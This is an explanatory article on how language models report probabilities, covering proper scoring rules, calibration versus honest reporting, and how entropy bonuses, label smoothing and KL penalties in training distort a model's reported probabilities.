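# Rewarding varied output and keeping probabilities honest in language models

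## What does it mean for a language model to report a probability honestly?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of a string is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In symbols, p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · … To produce text, the program draws the next token from the model's distribution given the text so far, appends it and repeats.

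*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) treats each of these steps as a classification problem. A neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. After "the cat sat on the", the tokens "mat", "floor" and "couch" should each get some of the probability.

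People who train and run language models often want varied output, such as several story ideas or many different attempts at a proof. They get it by rewarding spread-out distributions during training, or by flattening the distribution when they sample from it. But a user may use that same distribution to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and changing the probabilities to add variety may change what they mean. How much that matters depends on which probability the user reads and what they think it measures.

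### Three places to read a probability

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The *token probability* of "Canberra" is the probability that the final layer assigns to that word (or the product of its tokens' probabilities, if the word spans several tokens). The *answer frequency* is how often the model answers "Canberra" when asked the same question in a hundred separate runs. *Stated confidence* is a figure in the output itself, as in "Canberra, 85% sure". The model generates that "85%" from token probabilities, like any other text.

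If nothing alters the distribution during sampling, an answer's frequency approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. An answer with probability 0.7 appears seven times on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. An answer can also be worded in many ways ("Canberra", "It's Canberra"), and its probability is the sum over all of them. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer token may then have a probability near 1 on every run, even if seven runs in ten end at one answer and three at another, because that probability depends on the reasoning in a single run, while the answer frequency averages over the reasoning in all of them.

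Nothing comparable ties stated confidence to either of them. A model could write "60%" after every answer it ever gives.

In practice, the readings give different results. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, gave 23 open models multiple-choice questions in seven languages. They recorded the share of token probability on the top option, the share of ten samples that agreed, a written percentage, and a verbal hedge such as "probably", which they converted to a probability range using human judgements. Token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by agreement among samples, hedges, and written percentages. The written percentages tended to be multiples of five. Some of the verbal readings fell below 25%, although the most probable of four options must have a probability of at least 25%. Training the models to follow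 instructions made token probabilities and agreement among samples match accuracy less well, but made the verbal readings match it better. When the models had to write a free answer instead of picking a letter, hedges matched accuracy somewhat better than token probabilities, but both matched it poorly.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit, tested instruction-tuned models on a set of ten-option questions. The models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities.

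Even the token probability of a given answer depends on the text before it, so "the model's probability" is undefined until the prompt is specified. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, across five models and four datasets. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question, and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 model–dataset pairs when measured with the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 when measured with the original prompt.

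All three studies used small or mid-sized open models, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in the largest current systems. Even in those systems, one reading should not be substituted for another, because they are defined as different quantities.

### What the probability is about

The right probability for a language model to report depends on the model's job. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) shows this with a biased coin, such as one that lands heads 60% of the time. If the job is to continue text the way people write it, the model's probability for "heads" should match how often writers put "heads" in that spot, which need not be 60% of the time. If the job is to guess the next toss correctly as often as possible, the model should answer "heads" every time, with probability 1. The right number is 0.6 only if the job is to report the chance of the event itself.

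A model's probabilities can be honest about *what people write*, *what people prefer* as a response, or *whether an answer is true*. These can differ even in ordinary cases. Wagner and Abend cite work in which language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. That may accurately reflect what people write. They also cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that gave "flat" a 10% probability would match the survey but be badly wrong about the Earth. Preference can differ from both text and truth, because raters may favour a firm answer over a hedged one whether or not the firm answer is more likely to be right.

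Researchers often find that a chat model's token probabilities exceed its accuracy and call this a calibration failure. Wagner and Abend conclude that this is "a category error". They argue that training pushed the model to give its best response, which should then get all the probability, so nobody should have expected that probability to match the chance of being right. They suggest that users ask for the probability in words instead. Their argument about objectives seems sound, but it doesn't show which probability to trust in practice. In the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, token probabilities were the best guide to accuracy and written percentages were the worst. Wagner and Abend grant that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but they reply that better models can fix this, whereas token probabilities would need a different objective or different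 data.

### Scores that make honesty pay

Weather forecasters faced the problem of honest reporting long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that a badly chosen scoring system leads forecasters to "playing the system", forecasting something other than what they expect because it scores better. He proposed a score that gives them no advantage for doing this. The term "proper" for such scores dates from the late 1960s. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces how the idea spread through meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

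The definitions are short. A *scoring rule* S(p, i) gives a number to a reported distribution p once outcome i has happened; higher is better here. If the outcomes really follow a distribution q, the expected score of reporting p is

S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ · S(p, i).

The rule is *proper* if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, so that no report scores higher on average than the true distribution. It is *strictly proper* if every other report scores lower on average.

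The *log score* is S(p, i) = log pᵢ, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The expected loss from reporting p instead of q is

S(q, q) − S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ),

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It is never negative. To see this, use the fact that log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Then Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ≤ 0, and equality holds only when p = q.

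The *Brier score*, in the higher-is-better form that Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, use, is S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ². Its expected value is 2Σ qⱼpⱼ − Σ pⱼ², and completing the square turns this into

S(p, q) = Σⱼ qⱼ² − Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)².

The report affects only the last sum, which is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

The *linear score*, S(p, i) = pᵢ, by contrast, is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is Σ qᵢpᵢ, which is largest when the forecaster puts all the probability on the most likely outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) singles it out as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

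Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9. The expected scores for three possible reports, using natural logarithms, are as follows:

| Reported chance of rain | Log score if it rains | Log score if dry | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.441 | 0.740 | 0.660 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.325 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
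| 0.99 | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.470 | 0.804 | 0.892 |

The honest report of 0.9 scores best on average under the log and Brier scores. Under the linear score, 0.99 does better, and 1 would do better still. Someone who reports 0.99 beats the honest forecaster on every rainy day, which is nine days in ten, but under the log score they lose more on the one dry day than they gain on the other nine. The two proper scores also rank the dishonest reports differently. The log score penalizes 0.99 more than 0.7 because it falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, while the Brier score penalizes 0.7 more because its average penalty depends only on the squared distance from 0.9.

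The same geometry explains both, and Gneiting and Raftery prove it as a general theorem. For any strictly proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the true probability q, is a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) curve. Each possible report corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at that report, and the expected score for that report is the line's height at the true q. The line lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when the forecaster reports q.

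For the log score, the bowl is the negative of the *entropy*, H(q) = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and 0.325 for the 0.9 chance of rain (the figure in the table with its sign reversed). With two outcomes, it reaches its maximum of 0.693 when they are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret. It gives an effective number of options, which is 2 for a fair coin, about 1.4 for the rain forecast, and k for k equally likely tokens.

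### Why calibration is weaker than honesty

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. For language models, the usual version concerns only the top answer. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this confidence calibration and distinguishes it from the stricter distribution calibration, which requires the whole reported distribution to match the outcome frequencies.

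The standard measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy in b − confidence in b|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and gives 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 20 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

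ECE has known weaknesses. The result depends on how one draws the bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel. These weaknesses mattered little in the experiments by Kim and Kang. Switching between ways of estimating ECE shifted their comparison of stated confidence with token probability by 0.005 to 0.027, whereas changing the text before the answer shifted it by 0.287. Calibration itself has a more serious problem, which better measurement would not fix.

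A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell a wet day from a dry one. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts, for occasions on three of which it rained. A forecaster with no skill could have said "30%" every time and been perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of those occasions. Brier's score does reflect the difference in skill. In its original version, where lower is better, the constant forecast gets 0.42 and the actual forecasts get 0.19.

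Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, also used a simulation to show that poor forecasts can pass a calibration check. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number representing the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the weather from a bell curve centred on that number. One forecaster saw the state and issued exactly the right curve. Another ignored the state and issued the long-run distribution every time. Both passed a standard calibration check, as did two other forecasters whose individual forecasts were biased. Gneiting and colleagues concluded that forecasters should aim for *sharpness*, meaning concentrated forecasts, while staying calibrated.

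A language model might have enough information to be right 95% of the time on half of a set of questions, but only 25% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is then 60%. If it writes "60% sure" after every answer, its ECE is zero, but the user can't tell which answers to check. Scored on whether each answer is right or wrong, the constant 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.52, compared with 0.765 for reporting 95% and 25% where they apply (higher is better here).

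Here, a report is honest when it equals the probability that the model's information supports. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate honesty from accuracy exactly in *ALPHABET*, a system that trains a model to forecast news events. For any strictly proper score, the expected shortfall against an ideal forecaster is the sum of an information gap, which comes from evidence the model never gathered, and a reporting gap, which comes from reporting something other than what the gathered evidence supports. An honest forecaster has no reporting gap, and is calibrated even with an information gap. For example, if a weather forecaster without a barometer always reports the chance of rain given what they know, then in the long run it rains on 70% of the days that get a 70% forecast. But a calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily honest. Someone who always gives the base rate is calibrated, but has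 a reporting gap whenever they have better information.

### What each stage of training scores

Developers usually train a model in stages, and the stages do not score the same thing.

*Pretraining* has the model predict the next token across a large body of text. The training loss is the negative log score, so it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the distribution of what people write. Shao and colleagues explain that the log score became standard because it is the only strictly proper rule (up to rescaling) that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. The Brier score needs a sum over all possible outcomes, which is impractical for whole strings because their number grows exponentially with length. They also point out that honest probabilities for each token give honest probabilities for whole strings, because a string's probability is the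 product of its tokens' probabilities. This lets them train on the Brier score token by token.

The training data contain only one continuation of each context, never the full distribution. The true distribution still has the best expected value under a proper score, because the score is averaged over outcomes, but it is harder to learn from single continuations. Zucchet and colleagues find that storing a distribution over k equally likely tokens takes roughly k times as much of the final layer's capacity as storing one that puts all its probability on a single token, and that learning it is slower and noisier. A finite model trained with a proper score may therefore miss the true distribution, especially when that distribution is spread over many tokens.

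*Supervised fine-tuning* keeps the same loss but trains the model on example instructions with good responses. The log score still depends on the model's whole distribution, but it now favours the distribution of responses that the dataset's builders chose to include.

In learning from human preferences, people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical reward R(x), and the language model is then trained to produce outputs with high reward. R(x) scores a single sampled output x and doesn't depend on how probable the model made it. Unless another term is added, the objective is highest when the model puts "its entire probability mass on one optimal sequence", as *SuperHF* (2023) describes it.

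Developers therefore usually add a *KL penalty*, a cost on how far the model p moves from a reference model p₀, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The goal is to maximise

E[R(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does depend on the whole distribution, and it changes the optimum from a single point to a spread: p*(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β). If the reference model gives two replies equal probability and raters' rewards for them differ by 1, then β = 1 leaves a split of about 73 to 27, while β = 0.1 gives the better reply odds of about 22,000 to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading the training does aim at a definite distribution. It is a mixture of what people write and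 what they prefer, though, and truth enters only so far as raters reward it.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the raters with a checker, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against tests. The reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so it depends directly on correctness, but the checker still scores one sampled output at a time. Suppose the model can't tell a batch of questions apart, and the answer is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. If the model answers A with probability a, its expected reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which is the linear score from the rain example and is highest at a = 1. At that optimum, the model is right as often as it can be on those questions, but its token probabilities and answer frequencies both show certainty when the honest figure is 60%. Trainers often add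 a bonus for variety to keep some probability on the other answers, but the bonus can also distort the probabilities.

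## Why does adding a bonus for variety to a proper score distort the report?

A bonus for variety usually depends only on the distribution the model reports, not on the outcome. A weather forecaster who earned a bonus for spread-out forecasts would get the same bonus for a given forecast whether or not it rained. Adding the bonus h changes the objective from the score S(p, i) to S(p, i) + h(p), where p is the reported distribution and i is the outcome. If S is strictly proper and h is not constant, then for some beliefs the honest report no longer has the highest expected score.

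A bonus for variety distorts the report because a smooth proper score has zero slope at its peak. For someone who believes q, the expected score S(p, q) peaks at p = q, so moving the report a small distance δ away from q lowers the score by an amount proportional to δ². If the bonus has a nonzero slope at q, the same move in the right direction raises the bonus by an amount proportional to δ. For small enough δ the gain exceeds the loss, so some dishonest report earns a higher total than the honest one.

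### The proof

Let q be a belief that gives every outcome some probability, and let v be a shift of probability between outcomes, so that its entries sum to zero. The expected score S(p, q) is highest at p = q, so its derivative there in the direction v is zero, and the derivative of S(p, q) + h(p) is just the derivative of the bonus h. If honesty is optimal for this belief, h must have zero slope at q in every such direction. If honesty is optimal for every belief, h has zero slope everywhere, so it is constant. A constant bonus raises the score of every report equally, so it doesn't change which report is best.

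The result holds even without smoothness. Write d(p, q) for the expected loss from reporting p when q is true. If S and S + h are both proper, no misreport can gain more in bonus than it loses in score, so h(p) − h(q) ≤ d(p, q). Swapping the roles gives h(q) − h(p) ≤ d(q, p). Both losses are non-negative, so

|h(p) − h(q)| ≤ d(p, q) + d(q, p) = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · (S(q, i) − S(p, i)).

If we go from p to q in n equal steps and apply the bound to each, the bounds add up to 1/n of the bound for a single step from p to q. Since n can be as large as we like, h(p) and h(q) must be equal.

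Both proofs work directly from the definitions, but *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (Dawid, 2006) implies the same conclusion for smooth scores. Dawid proves that the slope of a proper score averages to zero at the true distribution. He then shows that if a proper score is known except for a term that depends only on the report, propriety determines that term up to a constant. So if S is already proper, adding a term that depends only on the report keeps it proper only if that term is constant.

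The tangent-line picture shows the same distortion. It comes from Gneiting and Raftery, who made rigorous a representation that Leonard Savage published in 1971. A bonus that depends only on the report p raises that report's line by h(p) without changing its slope. A line raised more than its neighbours then lies above them even at beliefs slightly different from its report, so that report becomes the best choice for those beliefs.

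Economists know a version of this from auctions. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) treats scoring rules and auction-like mechanisms as the same problem of rewarding someone for revealing private information. In an auction, the part of the reward that depends only on the bid is the payment. The "revenue equivalence" result is that, for a given rule about who gets what, the payments that make truthful bidding optimal are fixed up to a constant. A variety bonus is like a surcharge that varies with the bid, added to payments that already made truthful bidding optimal, so bidders would no longer always do best by bidding truthfully.

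Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change which report is best. For example, a forecaster who gets five extra points whenever it rains has no reason to change the forecast, because the forecast doesn't affect the rain.

Gneiting and Raftery also discuss a criterion that statisticians had used to compare models, in which a term that depends only on the report distorts it. The criterion penalises the squared distance between the forecast's mean and the outcome, plus the variance of the forecast. The best report is then a single point at the forecaster's mean, however uncertain the forecaster is. Reversing the sign of the variance term would turn it into a variety bonus. The forecaster could then improve the score without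 limit by widening the forecast, because the squared distance depends only on the forecast's mean and the outcome.

### An entropy bonus on the log score

The commonest bonus is entropy. With two outcomes, a model that believes the first has probability q and reports p has the expected objective

q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p) + λ · H(p),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. Setting the derivative to zero gives

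(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) = λ · ln(p / (1 − p)), or q = p + λ · p(1 − p) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

The objective is concave (dome-shaped) in p, so this is the only optimum. The best reports for several beliefs are as follows:

| Weight λ | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.7 | Belief 0.9 | Belief 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.698 | 0.898 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.879 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.636 | 0.790 | 0.902 |
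| 1 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.713 | 0.782 |

At λ = 0.5, a model whose estimate of the chance of rain is 90% gets the highest expected total by reporting 79%. Compared with an honest report, this lowers the expected log score by 0.043 but raises the bonus by 0.094. With an estimate of 100%, the best report is about 90%. An estimate of 50% isn't distorted, because entropy is already at its maximum there.

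The error shrinks as λ gets smaller. For small λ it is roughly λ · q(1 − q) · ln(q / (1 − q)), and for any λ it is at most about 0.22λ. Near certainty it shrinks much faster. If the model is certain (q = 1), its report falls short of 1 by about e^(−1/λ), which is 0.00005 at λ = 0.1.

The size of the distortion also depends on the score. With the Brier score in place of the log score, the same calculation gives q = p + (λ/4) · ln(p / (1 − p)), where q is the belief and p is the report. At λ = 0.5, the 90% belief becomes a report of 76%.

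With more than two outcomes, the condition for the log score becomes

qᵢ = pᵢ · (1 + λ · (ln pᵢ + H(p))).

An outcome's reported probability is honest when it equals e^(−H(p)), which is one divided by the effective number of options. More likely outcomes get too little probability, and less likely ones get too much.

A small bonus can distort a language model's report much more than the two-outcome table suggests. Entropy can't exceed 0.69 with two outcomes, but it can reach 10.8 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the bonus can be much larger. At λ = 0.1, a model that is certain of the next token gets the best total score by giving that token a probability of 0.99995 if there is one alternative, but only 0.81 if there are 49,999.

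Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, used this objective to train four copies of a 410-million-parameter language model from scratch with different weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log score, so lower is better. Distinct-4 measures variety by how many of the four-word sequences in the output are different.

| Weight λ | Perplexity | Distinct-4 |
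|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra prefers λ = 5 and argues that its high perplexity reflects improved diversity rather than degraded quality. That might be defensible for the prose, but not for the probabilities. The rise in perplexity from 48.4 to 786.5 means that the probability the model gave to the actual next token fell, on a geometric average, by a factor of 16.

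The weight of 0.1 is easier to justify. It brought the average frequency of 24 stylistic features, such as bullet points and semicolons, from 0.63 to 0.96 times the human rate. But Mahapatra generated the text with a sampling setting that sharpens the distribution, so the distortion from the bonus may have partly offset the distortion from sampling.

### Label smoothing, the confidence penalty and rare outcomes

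Machine-learning researchers were adding such terms to classifiers long before anyone worried about repetitive chatbots, mainly to stop networks from becoming overconfident. In *label smoothing*, the trainer replaces each observed label with a blend that puts 1 − ε on the label and spreads ε evenly over all K possible outcomes. The expected objective is

Σᵢ ((1 − ε) · qᵢ + ε/K) · ln pᵢ,

which is the ordinary log score with the blend in place of the truth. Since the log score is strictly proper, the optimum is the blend itself, pᵢ = (1 − ε) · qᵢ + ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and two outcomes, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.86, and certainty becomes 0.95.

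In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) studied the *confidence penalty*, another name for the entropy bonus of the previous section, and pointed out that it closely resembles label smoothing. If u is the uniform distribution, label smoothing amounts to adding a multiple of KL(u ‖ p) to the loss. The confidence penalty amounts to adding a multiple of KL(p ‖ u), which differs only in the order of the two distributions.

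Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, joined the two in a single family with a parameter α between 0 and 1:

J_α = (H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)) / (α(1 − α)).

The numerator of J_α is the entropy of a mixture of u and p, minus the weighted average of their entropies. J_α becomes the confidence penalty as α approaches 0 and label smoothing as α approaches 1. Every member of the family depends only on the report and is zero only when the report is uniform, so adding any of them to a proper score makes it improper.

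KL(u ‖ p) contains −ln pᵢ for every outcome, so label smoothing imposes an infinite penalty if any outcome has zero probability. Meister and colleagues prove that the penalty stays finite for every α below 1. They see this as an advantage, because a language model should be able to assign zero probability to ungrammatical continuations.

The confidence penalty and label smoothing can have the same effect on likely outcomes but very different effects on unlikely ones. With two outcomes, a confidence penalty with λ = 0.1 turns a belief of 0.9 into a report of 0.879, as does label smoothing with ε = 0.053. But when the belief is 0.1%, the best report is about 0.25% under the confidence penalty and 2.7% under label smoothing. When the belief is zero, the figures are 0.005% and 2.6%.

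In trained translation models, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. Meister and colleagues compared models of nearly equal entropy and measured the share of words that received a probability below e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The share was 54% with the confidence penalty and 38% with label smoothing. Below e^(−15), or about 1 in 3.3 million, the shares were 0.7% and 0.0%.

These small probabilities matter when someone samples from the model. If a model matched its smoothed target exactly at ε = 0.1, one token in ten, on average, would be drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The chance of generating 100 tokens with none drawn this way would be about 1 in 38,000.

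Pereyra and colleagues also describe a version of the confidence penalty that applies only when entropy falls below a threshold. For uncertain beliefs, the honest report stays optimal because the bonus is flat above the threshold. For confident beliefs, however, this version can produce the same report from different beliefs. With two outcomes, a threshold of 0.5 and λ = 0.5, every belief from 0.80 to about 0.91 leads to a report of 0.80, because entropy crosses the threshold there. The ordinary entropy bonus gives different beliefs different reports, so someone who knows λ can calculate the belief from the report.

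### When limited data justifies the bias

Defenders of these penalties can reply that the proof uses the expected score under the true distribution, whereas a real model learns from a finite sample and may *overfit*, meaning that it treats chance patterns in the sample as real regularities. An overfitted classifier is typically too confident on new cases, so a penalty that lowers confidence may bring its reports closer to the truth. Waghmare and Ziegel make the related point that strictly proper scores regularise differently when the sample is finite.

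The reply is correct within limits, which a coin example can show. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone estimates this from n tosses. The report with the best log score on those tosses is the observed share of heads, which has an average squared error of 0.21/n. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 pulls the estimate towards one half. This lowers the variance but adds a fixed bias, so the error becomes 0.1701/n + 0.0004.

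| Tosses | Squared error, observed share | Squared error, smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0174 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.00057 |

Smoothing helps with ten tosses, and it helps even more under the log score, because ten heads in a row happen 2.8% of the time and the unsmoothed estimate then gives tails a probability of zero. The two methods do equally well at about 100 tosses, and at 1,000 the smoothed error is nearly three times as large as the unsmoothed one. The best ε for n tosses of this coin is 5.25/(n + 5.25), which is 0.34 for ten tosses and 0.005 for a thousand. If a trainer keeps ε fixed while the data grow, eventually only the bias remains. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) explains that a classifier trained with an improper score converges to a transformed version of the true probability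 even with infinitely many observations.

Pereyra and colleagues found that the confidence penalty helped when data were scarce. They trained a 66-million-parameter network for 55 passes over the Penn Treebank, a standard language-modelling benchmark. The penalty lowered perplexity on the test text from 78.4 to 74.7, while label smoothing lowered it to 76.6. Since perplexity comes from a proper score on text outside the training set, this is good evidence that the penalised model's probabilities were closer to the truth.

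The penalty stopped helping when something else had already dealt with the overfitting. In English-to-German translation, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 21.24 to 22.52. When the network used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the score was 23.41 without the penalty and 23.4 with it. In image classification, the penalty cut the error rate from 7.04% to 6.77%, but it didn't help when the researchers enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images. Dropout didn't help on the enlarged set either, which suggests that little overfitting remained.

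Better accuracy is weaker evidence of honest probabilities than a better proper score is. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, analysed simple linear classifiers with label smoothing and similar penalties. Without a penalty, a classifier that can separate its training examples perfectly grows more confident as training continues. A penalty gives each example a finite target. In an idealised case with a noise-free signal, this halved the number of examples the classifier needed, from two per input dimension to one. Accuracy hardly depended on the strength of the penalty, but the size of the classifier's weights, which sets its confidence, depended on it heavily. So a penalty can make a classifier more accurate even though its confidence reflects the trainer's choice of strength rather than the evidence.

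A similar split appears in translation experiments by Meister and colleagues, who argue that fitting the training data closely is at odds with good calibration and that entropy penalties ease the problem. On one German-to-English task, the confidence penalty raised BLEU from 35.7 to 37.5. But they used beam search, which looks for the single most probable output and so depends on how the model ranks candidates. From the lowest band of entropy to the highest, BLEU rose from 34.3 to 34.6 with beam search but fell from 26.0 to 1.5 with random sampling. Models with flatter distributions also often gave the human translation a lower probability, which is a worse log score. The penalties improved the choice of translation, but that is little evidence that the probabilities were honest.

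A lower expected calibration error (ECE) can also mislead. Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, show that if a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is just its average confidence minus its accuracy. Lowering confidence on every answer then lowers ECE until the model is no longer overconfident. In one of their examples, label smoothing reduced ECE from 4.80% to 3.93% but made confidence a worse guide to which answers to check. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 90% to 78%.

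One remedy is to shrink the penalty as data accumulate. *Information Gap and Feasibility-Aware Inference in Binomial Logistic Mixtures* (2026) estimates the probability that each observation belongs to one of two hidden groups. It uses an entropy weight of √(log n / n), which is about 0.16 for 200 observations and 0.02 for 20,000. The penalty still pushed the probabilities too close to 50/50 when each observation was a single yes or no and carried little information about its group. The Brier score improved, but with 200 observations an index of agreement with the true groups (0 for chance, 1 for a perfect match) fell from 0.067 to 0.012.

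The finite-data defence is therefore strongest when a model makes many passes over a small dataset and the trainer chooses the penalty's weight by a proper score on held-out data. It could well apply to fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. It is much weaker for pretraining, where the model sees a huge body of text only once or a few times, because there is less overfitting to correct. It no longer holds if the trainer raises the weight until the outputs look varied enough, because the variety people want from a story generator would match the amount needed to correct the model's overconfidence only by luck.

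## When is a term that rewards variety part of an honest objective?

A variety bonus spoils a proper score because the score is already highest at the honest report. Reinforcement learning usually starts from an objective without that property, because the reward R(x) for a sampled output x doesn't depend on the output's probability. The average reward is

E[R(x)] = Σₓ p(x) · R(x),

which is linear in the probabilities. Moving probability from one output to a better-paid one always raises the total, so the maximum puts all of it on the output with the highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any split between them is equally good.

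Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two replies, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. The first earns a slightly higher reward, so a model that maximises reward gives it every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this collapse onto one output to the objective rather than to a lack of exploration. Under idealised training, the log ratio of two outputs' probabilities grows at a steady rate set by the gap in their rewards, so even a small gap eventually drives the worse output's probability towards zero.

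For the model to end up with honest uncertainty, the objective needs an extra term that depends on the whole distribution. The right term depends on the reward. Entropy works exactly for one kind of reward, but for another kind it fails no matter how it is weighted.

### An entropy bonus with the right weight

Suppose the reward is log q(x), where q is the distribution that the model ought to report. With an entropy bonus of weight λ, the objective is

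Σₓ p(x) · log q(x) − λ · Σₓ p(x) · log p(x).

At the optimum, moving a little probability between any two outputs does not improve the objective, so log q(x) − λ · log p(x) must be the same for every x. This gives p(x) proportional to q(x)^(1/λ). If q is an 80/20 split, λ = 0.5 sharpens it to 94/6 and λ = 2 flattens it to 67/33. Only λ = 1 returns 80/20, because the objective then equals −KL(p ‖ q), which is highest when p = q.

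The log score from the previous section averages log p over outcomes drawn from q, and it is highest at p = q with no entropy term. The objective here instead averages log q over outputs drawn from p, so without the entropy term it is highest when p puts all its probability on a single output.

The weight of 1 also depends on the units of the reward. If the trainer halves every reward, the honest weight falls to 0.5.

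A trainer can't normally use log q(x) as the reward, because that would require knowing q already. But rewards learned from human comparisons come close to log q(x), where q is the distribution of people's preferences.

### Rewards learned from preferences

Trainers commonly fit these rewards with the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the odds that a rater prefers reply x to reply x′ are exp(R(x) − R(x′)). If 80% of raters prefer x, the fitted rewards differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Each reply's reward is then the log of its share of the preferences, plus a constant, so an entropy weight of 1 would reproduce the 80/20 split.

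The usual objective has a KL penalty instead. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that this penalty does two jobs at once, since

−β · KL(p ‖ p₀) = β · H(p) + β · Σₓ p(x) · log p₀(x).

The first term is an entropy bonus. The second pulls the model towards outputs that the reference model p₀ finds likely. Their method, *Soft Preference Learning*, gives the entropy its own weight α and leaves β on the pull towards the reference. At the optimum, R(x) + β · log p₀(x) − α · log p(x) is the same for every output, so

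p(x) is proportional to p₀(x)^(β/α) · exp(R(x)/α).

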